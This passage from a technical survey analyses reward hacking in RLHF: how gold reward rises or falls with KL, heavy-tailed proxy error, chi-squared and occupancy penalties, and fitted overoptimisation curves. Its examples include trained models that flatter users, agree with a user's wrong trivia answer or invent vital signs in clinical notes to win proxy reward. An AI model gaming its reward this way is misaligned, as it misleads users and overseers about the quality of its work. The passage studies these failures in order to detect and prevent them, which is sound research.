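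Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A high proxy score comes partly from gold reward and partly from error, in proportion to their variances. If gold reward has a variance of 0.75 and the error 0.25, three quarters of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Best-of-1,000 then raises the proxy reward by 3.24, the gold reward by 2.43 and the error by 0.81, compared with the ceiling of 1.72 on the error.

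Gold reward makes up the same share of the proxy gain at any KL. For the optimal KL-penalised policy in this example, gold reward rises by 0.75√(2K), which is 1.5 at 2 nats and 3.0 at 8. Undeserved reward, the gap between proxy and gold, also keeps growing, but gold reward never falls. Even if noise made up 90% of the variance, gold reward would keep rising at a tenth of the rate of the proxy. So there is no KL at which a developer should stop, and a threshold of 10 nats, say, would only give up some of the improvement.

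This result does not depend on normal distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can make gold reward arbitrarily high. They add that independence seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiments. Their gold reward fell, so either the noise broke the identity's assumptions or there was another kind of error. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, the failure of a reward model on responses unlike its training data.

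### What has to be added for a peak

With a finite list of possible answers, it is possible to compute the whole curve of gold reward against KL. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) do this in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Write $\hat{r}$ for the proxy reward, $r^{\star}$ for the gold reward and $\pi_\beta$ for the optimal policy at a given beta. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat{r}] - \log Z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^{\star}] = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat{r}(a)/\beta}\, r^{\star}(a), \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat{r}(a)/\beta}$$

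KL depends only on the proxy reward and the reference policy. Gold reward appears only in the second formula, so two tasks with the same proxy reward and the same KL can have completely different gold rewards.

Three answers are enough for a peak. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with two common answers and a rare one that the proxy overrates. Keep its probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and suppose that a good answer has a gold reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, a poor answer has 0 and 0, and a rare hack has a gold reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2. Under the reference policy, proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.86, which would look excellent in a validation report. Lowering beta gives this curve:

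| Beta | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 0.625 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.26 | 1.68 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.04 | 1.86 | 0.14 |

At first the policy mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Later it replaces good answers with the hack, and in the limit it gives only the hack, with a KL of 3.9 nats and a gold reward of zero.

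*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that as 1/β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy. Gold reward therefore rises as long as better answers tend to get higher proxy scores under that policy, and falls once they tend to get lower ones. In the example, gold reward starts to fall when the average proxy reward reaches 1.00, the good answer's score, because beyond that point the good answer scores below average and loses probability.

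The same calculation shows what KL leaves out. Along this path, KL grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the proxy reward. Dividing one rate by the other gives the change in gold reward per additional nat:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^{\star}]}{d\,\mathrm{KL}} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r^{\star}, \hat{r})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(\hat{r})}$$

The fraction is the slope of a regression line of gold reward on proxy reward, fitted to the current policy's responses. With independent normal noise, the slope is constant and positive, so no peak appears. A peak appears only if the slope changes sign as the policy moves. Estimating the slope requires gold rewards for fresh responses.

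Small changes to the error can move the peak or remove it. If the hack starts with a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and the two common answers share the rest equally, gold reward peaks at 0.96, at a KL of 0.65 nats. At that KL, the policy in the original example is past its peak and has a gold reward of about 0.69. If the proxy gives the hack a score of 0.9 instead of 2, the hack is still badly overrated, but the good answer has the highest proxy score and gold reward rises all the way to 1.

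*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the gold reward curve under best-of-n and related methods: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, it falls from the start because the proxy scores the bad outputs higher. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward is too general. If the example had a fourth answer, with a proxy reward of 3, a gold reward of 1 and a probability of one in 10 million, gold reward would rise to 0.71, fall to about 0.02 and climb back towards 1. The theorem does hold if the average gold reward at each proxy score turns at most once as the score increases.

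Zhu and colleagues also show how ordinary preference data can lead a reward model to overrate an answer. Their example has one option with a gold reward of 1 and two with 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the reward model that best fits the data scores the third option above the first by an unlimited margin, and a policy trained hard enough against it will always choose the third. More comparisons of that pair would correct the mistake.

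They then simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, starting from a policy that chose every option equally often. With standard reward-model training, gold reward eventually fell as KL grew. With a training method that gives less weight to rarely compared pairs, gold reward reached its maximum at a large KL and stayed at that level. They plotted a single random seed because the curve depended heavily on which comparisons happened to be in the data.

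## Theory of how hacking can occur at a small KL

A new behaviour adds little KL if the reference policy already shows it fairly often, or if the trained policy shows it only on rare occasions. Suppose a policy gives only responses with some property A, in the same proportions as the reference policy. As noted for best-of-n, its KL then depends only on P(A), the share of the reference policy's responses that have the property:

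$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log P(A)$$

No policy that always shows the property can have a smaller KL. If the reference policy opens 5% of its answers by flattering the user, a policy that always does so can have a KL as low as 3.0 nats. KL is also averaged over prompts. If the policy always flatters on 2% of prompts, such as requests for feedback on the user's own poem, and matches the reference policy on the rest, the average is 0.06 nats. Sampling noise like that in the film-review test would hide this change. A developer who computed KL separately for each kind of prompt could still see the 3.0 nats.

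Most changes are partial. Raising a behaviour's share of responses from a to b costs at least

$$b \log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

nats, and exactly that if nothing else changes. Raising flattery from 5% to 50% on a prompt costs 0.83 nats. The minimum also holds when a and b are averages over many prompts.

### Heavy-tailed error

The damage from a rare behaviour depends on how badly the reward model overrates it. Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability 0.0001, and the reward model overrates that response by 100 but scores everything else correctly. If a new policy raises that probability to 0.05 and scales down all the others proportionally, its KL from the reference policy is 0.26 nats, and the reward model's average error rises by 4.99.

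The error has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If it were light-tailed with a spread of 1, the square-root bound would limit the rise to 0.72. The bound still holds here, but the spread it uses has to account for the rare response, which increases the spread from 1 to 23 and the limit from 0.72 to 17.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit disappears if the proxy reward has a finite mean and a heavy tail under the reference policy. A heavy tail means that the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly, as $t$ grows, than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Under these conditions, for any reward target and any positive KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has a mean proxy reward above the target.

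Their proof moves a little probability to responses with rewards above a threshold t, so that those responses have a total probability of c/t. Each has a reward of at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{reward} > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises while the gain stays at c. The worked example fits this pattern with c = 5 if an error of size t has a probability of 1/t²:

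| Error of the overrated response | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 thousand | 5% | 0.26 | 4.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.038 | 5.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 0.005 | 5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0005% | 0.00007 | 5.00 |

If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same moves would require about 5 nats in every row, because the logarithm would then grow as fast as t.

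The proof also applies to language models because a policy can multiply the probability of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. The KL between that policy and the reference policy then equals the KL between their reward distributions. Any distribution over complete responses can be produced by choosing one token at a time, so a language model could in principle implement it.

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if a quantity is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as KL goes to zero. So if the gold reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the policy ends up no better or worse than the reference policy. But if the harm from rare responses is itself heavy-tailed, the theorem about heavy-tailed error applies to the harm too, and a small KL doesn't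 limit it.

They find a similar result for a policy that keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold, which is roughly what best-of-n does. If error and gold reward are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average gold reward back to the reference level. KL is large in this case because, by the identity above, it equals minus the log of the small share of responses that pass. Heavy-tailed error can therefore eliminate the gain in gold reward from optimisation whether KL is near zero or very large.

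### Light tails without independence

The light-tailed guarantee described earlier requires the error to be independent of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues show with an example that an error averaging zero at every level of gold reward is not enough. In the example, gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy has normal noise with variance 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and no noise elsewhere.

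A very high proxy score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre response with large positive noise, because excellent responses get no such boost. The average gold reward of the selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses with a gold reward near 1 need the least noise to pass a high threshold. With either limit, gold reward stops improving however hard the optimiser selects.

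They think this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Text that triggers large errors may also tend to have features that people dislike.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Reinforcement learning usually has to sample a response before reinforcing it. With batches of 512, the response in the last row of the table would appear about once in 2 billion batches. The hacks with the smallest KL are therefore the hardest to find. A response with a reward of 100 would also stand out in a log of the highest rewards, even if it barely changed the KL. A model that had worked out how its reward is computed might produce such a response without first finding it by trial and error, but this concern is more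 speculative.

Kwa and colleagues don't expect ordinary KL-penalised training to end with a KL near zero. They think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, in which case gold reward might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Their informal argument considers a policy that can change the quality of its normal responses, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are. With KL fixed, the policy can make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or lowering the quality of its normal responses. Once the average proxy reward is large, most of it comes from hacks, so lowering quality loses less reward than hacking less often.

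A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, as researchers commonly do when training agents on Atari games. But clipping introduces errors if the gold reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would not reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

### Tail tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores were close to normally distributed for the smaller model on random token sequences and for Starling on 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were harder to interpret and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

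Sampling gives little information about very rare responses. A sample of 16,000 responses has an 80% chance of including the one in the first row of the table, but only a 1.6% chance of including the one in the second. So they also ran a search that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,340 under Llama, or about −10 per token.

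A policy that gave this text 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL of 0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues put the gain in average reward at 0.0257. That figure implies that Llama's own responses average −0.33, but their printed formula uses +0.33, which would make the gain 0.0190. Either gain is tiny for that much KL. A policy with the same KL could give only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise a normally distributed reward by nearly five standard deviations.

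A hack can occur at a small KL if its error is large relative to minus the log of its reference probability. In the worked example, the error is 100 and minus the log probability is 9.2. The text the search found scored about 2.6 above average, and its minus log probability was 1,340. But the search optimised only the score, not likelihood, so it found gibberish. A fluent response that Starling overrated by as much could require far less KL.

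The tests also measured the reward's tail, because the error is unknown without a gold reward. Kwa and colleagues argue that a heavy-tailed error would normally make the reward heavy-tailed too. They add that their search could not cover all possible text and that future reward sources might have heavier tails.

### Coverage and chi-squared divergence

In the worked example, KL is small because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The overrated response became 500 times more likely, and log 500 is only 6.2. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

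$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

For the example it is 24.9. It stays at about 25 in every row of the table above, while KL falls almost to zero.

The average ratio, without the −1, is a coverage coefficient. It measures how well data from the reference policy cover the responses that the trained policy gives. Write e for the proxy's error on a response. Reweighting from one policy to the other and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

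$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the mean squared error on the reference policy's own responses. More preference data from that policy can reduce it. In the example it is 1, so the average error under the trained policy is at most √25.9, or 5.09, and the actual value is 5.0. This bound holds whenever the mean squared error is finite, even without light tails.

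*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) builds a training method on this inequality. Its definition of chi-squared includes an extra factor of ½, so its value for the example would be 12.5. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy can make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, where R is the range of the reward. Adding the paper's version of chi-squared to the KL penalty lowers this limit to 1 + R/β. When R = 10β, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

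Suppose every response in the worked example has the same proxy reward except the overrated one, which scores 100 more. A KL penalty with a beta of 16 lets the probability of that response rise to 5%. With the chi-squared penalty and the same beta, it reaches only 0.07%.

A chi-squared penalty also holds back harmless changes. Making a habit A universal gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/P(A) − 1, which is 19 for an opening that the reference policy uses 5% of the time and 99 for one it uses 1% of the time. The effects of small changes at each token also multiply, whereas in KL they add. The policy in the earlier example, which picks the likelier of two acceptable words more often, has a KL of 17 nats over 300 such tokens but a chi-squared divergence of about 2.5 trillion. Chi-squared is therefore a poor number to plot for long responses, since a few responses with enormous probability ratios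 would dominate any estimate.

### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has four possible answers and a dataset of n comparisons. With n = 10, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers 5% of the time each and a useless answer 40% of the time. The gold reward is 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for one of the rare answers, and 0 for the other rare answer and the useless one.

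About 12% of such datasets contain neither rare answer. The reward model then cannot learn from the data which one is good, and it may rank the bad one above the good one. With this mistaken reward and a beta of 0.217, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad rare answer 48% of the time and earns a gold reward of 0.24, below the reference policy's 0.30. With the combined chi-squared and KL penalty and the same reward and beta, the policy gives that answer 15% of the time and earns 0.36.

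Much of the difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same beta. The second policy has a KL of 0.21 nats, compared with 0.96 for the first. But the shape of the penalty also matters, because a KL-penalised policy held to 0.21 nats would still give the bad answer 18% of the time and earn only 0.33.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It takes the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, treats beta times the log of that ratio as the response's reward, and trains the policy so that these rewards predict people's choices. "Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" introduces a variant, χPO, that adds the ratio itself to the log ratio and clips extreme values. The paper proves that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy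 grows with that policy's coverage coefficient, which is larger when the policy favors responses that are rare under the reference policy. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst coverage among all the policies that training could produce, so badly covered responses can do harm even when a good, well-covered policy exists.

In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds:

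| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With standard settings, a beta of 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does much less damage than DPO when the penalty is weak or training runs too long. However, χPO also had a much lower KL at the same beta, and Huang and colleagues did not compare the two at equal KL. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but it does not show that χPO produces more gold reward per nat of KL.

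### Correlated proxies

A developer who knows how well the proxy correlates with gold reward can use chi-squared divergence to derive a guarantee about gold reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a usable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with gold reward on the reference policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy makes gold reward lower than the reference policy's. This is a stricter definition than one that counts any gain in proxy reward that gold reward doesn't match.

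Let Δ be the change in an average reward from the reference policy to the trained one, and σ the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. They prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With both rewards scaled to a variance of 1, the part of the proxy that gold reward doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy can raise the average of that part by at most the square root in the formula, and the rest of the proxy gain must come from an increase in gold reward.

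Suppose gold reward in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1 and the overrated response is of average quality. The correlation is then 0.71. The proxy gains 3.53 standard deviations and the square root is also 3.53, so the guaranteed gain in gold reward is zero. The actual gain is also zero, because the policy has only replaced some responses with another of average quality. Using the error's standard deviation in the square-root KL bound instead would have wrongly implied a gain of at least 4.27.

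The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation r. If a validation set missed the overrated response, the correlation would look perfect and the formula would guarantee a gain in true reward equal to the whole proxy gain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation below 1, there are tasks where a better policy exists but the formula cannot guarantee any gain.

### Occupancy measures

Hacking can also occur at a small KL when small changes in an agent's actions add up over many steps. A KL penalty normally compares the probabilities of actions in each situation the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues simulate diabetes treatment, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on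 action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in gold reward. They instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there.

The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the whole response counts as one action. The researchers expect the difference to matter for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

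They compared the penalties in four control tasks and in RLHF, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. The table shows the median gold reward (higher is better) over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
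|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Training without a penalty led to hacking in every task. In traffic control, where the proxy was average speed, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. Applying the penalty to occupancy measures instead of actions helped in all four control tasks. When the penalty was applied to actions, chi-squared did better than KL in only two of the five tasks, traffic control and RLHF.

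In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty outperformed the KL penalty by 0.13, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so the evidence that chi-squared is the better penalty for language models is weak. The chi-squared results varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are a problem for a KL penalty on occupancy measures, just as they are for one on actions.

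### Rare errors that the reference policy hides

Another remedy is to correct the proxy before training, which requires finding its errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues study this in their model of rare bad outputs. In the full version, the reference policy's total probability of a bad output, ε, is divided equally among K different bad outputs. The KL of moving to bad outputs depends on ε, not on K. If ε is 0.1%, raising the total to 10% takes 0.37 nats, whether there is one bad output or a thousand.

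Correcting the proxy gets harder as K grows. If each label corrects only its own output, finding all the bad outputs takes on the order of K log K labels even with the best possible sampling, and about 1/ε times as many if the outputs come from the reference policy.

Their solution is to label outputs sampled from a distribution they call the envelope. To construct it, they consider all rewards within some distance of the current proxy, find the highest probability that a policy optimised for any of those rewards would give each output, and scale these probabilities to sum to one. This favours outputs that training might make common, even if they are rare now. In the simplified model, this method needs only on the order of K log K labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a related approach for control tasks. Its method collects comparisons between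 the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy and that of the reference policy, and mainly lowers rewards that the proxy set too high.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the envelope on trivia questions where the user says they believe a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and the proxy was a language-model judge told to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% afterwards. By the formula for partial changes, an increase of that size can occur at a KL as small as 0.67 nats.

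With 256 labels on the reference policy's answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% for 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Collecting a label for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the reference policy.

They also trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy, a judge that scored completeness, overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions based on eight notes with gold scores. GPT-5.6 Terra produced the gold scores because physician review was too expensive.

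When the eight notes came from the reference policy, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, and average gold reward fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the notes came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and average gold reward was 0.658. The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases. An increase in fabrication from 1.6% to 19.8% requires a KL of only 0.33 nats.

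## Experiments that track gold reward against KL within one method

In theory, gold reward can rise, fall or do both as KL grows, so experiments are needed to find out which happens in practice. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement. They needed gold scores for many responses at many levels of optimisation, which would have cost too much to collect from human labelers, so they used a large reward model instead. This model labeled the training data for the proxy reward models and scored the policies' responses.

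### The synthetic setup

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and tested the proxies on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

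The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human-written answers. The researchers optimised it against each proxy using either PPO with no KL penalty or best-of-n. They then shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

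With both optimisers, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients a and b differ between optimisers and between reward models. If independent normal noise were the only error, b would be zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. The fit alone cannot confirm this, since other kinds of error could produce the same curve.

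The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{peak}} = e^{2a/b - 2}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, as an illustration. The peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400:

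| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

The top of this curve is very flat. Any n between about 120 and 31,000 gives a gold reward within 5% of the maximum, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. The flatness also makes it hard to tell from measurements near the top exactly where the peak is.

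The location of the peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. With a = 1 and b = 1/3, gold reward peaks at 55 nats. Lowering b by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats, while the same change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is also flat near its peak, so a developer who stopped at 106 nats when the true peak was at 55 would lose 7% of the maximum gold reward.

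### How well the curves extrapolate

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. This is strong evidence for the formula, since they could not have adjusted its shape to suit the later data. But the 60-fold increase in n raised d, the square root of KL, by only 30%, so the test covers a fairly short part of the curve. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the low-KL part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen high-KL data when they chose that formula.

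"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The square-root bound supports this warning. If gold rewards are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than 1.41d, yet the curve with a = 1 and b = 1/3 exceeds that limit at any KL below 0.08 nats. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope but made extrapolation substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d required an extra coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one. The formula therefore summarizes the measured range and is not a reliable guide to how much gold reward a policy can gain at very small KL.

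Proxy reward was harder to fit. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d at high KL, but no formula they tried fitted it satisfactorily, and their fits underestimated it when extrapolated.

### KL compared with a step count

Because KL rises steadily during reinforcement learning, within any one run it may carry no more information than the number of training steps. In the runs without a penalty, d was roughly a constant c times the step count s. Substituting cs for d in the fitted curve gives

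$$R = s\,(a' - b' \log s), \qquad a' = c\,(a - b\log c), \qquad b' = c\,b$$

This is the same formula with different coefficients, so a plot of gold reward against steps would have the same shape and fit about as well. For best-of-n, the plotted KL is calculated from n, so it adds no information beyond n. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as such plots suggest, because the formula used to calculate KL from n can only overstate KL.

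Showing that KL is more informative than steps requires comparing runs that reach the same KL after different numbers of steps. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so it must have needed more steps to reach its peak, and a step count would not have lined up the two peaks. The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. In their runs with different KL penalties, gold reward also depended on the KL reached and not on how long a run took to reach it.

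In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, known as direct alignment methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta and one full pass over the data for each model. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset. Across the final models, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Training length cannot explain the pattern because it was the same for every model, but beta could, since it largely determined the final KL.

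Rafailov and colleagues also followed individual runs. With a weak KL penalty, most runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL rose. KL and training time again increased together, so either could have predicted the decline.

*Better Call Reward* describes a recent case with the same ambiguity, a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives these figures for three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions:

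| Step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell as both KL and the step count rose. If the logged values were the KL of whole responses to the test questions, the square-root bound would allow accuracy to change by at most 8 percentage points between steps 15 and 45, but the observed change was 17. Sampling error on 84 questions could account for some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that the training code averaged KL over tokens. In a 300-token answer, 0.00725 nats per token adds up to 2.2 nats, and at that value the bound allows any change in accuracy. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, so the decline itself was real.

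### Policy size in other experiments

Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affects the peak, but they tested only two sizes, and later work with other methods did not find the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues found that, under the same settings, their 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation. But direct alignment derives its reward from the policy itself, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues kept the proxy the same when they changed the policy size.

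*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training without a reference policy in the objective. At similar KLs, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, while models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse in the same way. Size doesn't easily explain this, since the middle model did worst. The difference may just reflect unstable training, but a KL that was safe for one model was still unsafe for another.

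### Why the peak has to be measured

Using the peak formulas requires estimating a and b from gold rewards. Early measurements may not be enough, because curves that look alike before the peak can reach it at very different values of d. Rafailov and colleagues found that the logarithmic formula fitted their win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, had a similar error.

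The choice between the two shapes matters when extrapolating. For example, a best-of-n-style curve can be chosen to match the reinforcement-learning curve with a = 1 and b = 1/3 at 4 and 25 nats. The two curves differ by less than 6% between those points, but the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 55 nats and the best-of-n-style curve at 23. A developer with slightly noisy gold scores up to 25 nats could not tell whether gold reward had just peaked or would keep rising until more than twice that KL.

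Best-of-n at least makes the measurement efficient. A developer can sample N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, sort them by proxy reward from lowest to highest, and obtain a gold score $g_i$ for each. The estimated gold reward for any n up to N is then

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_i$$

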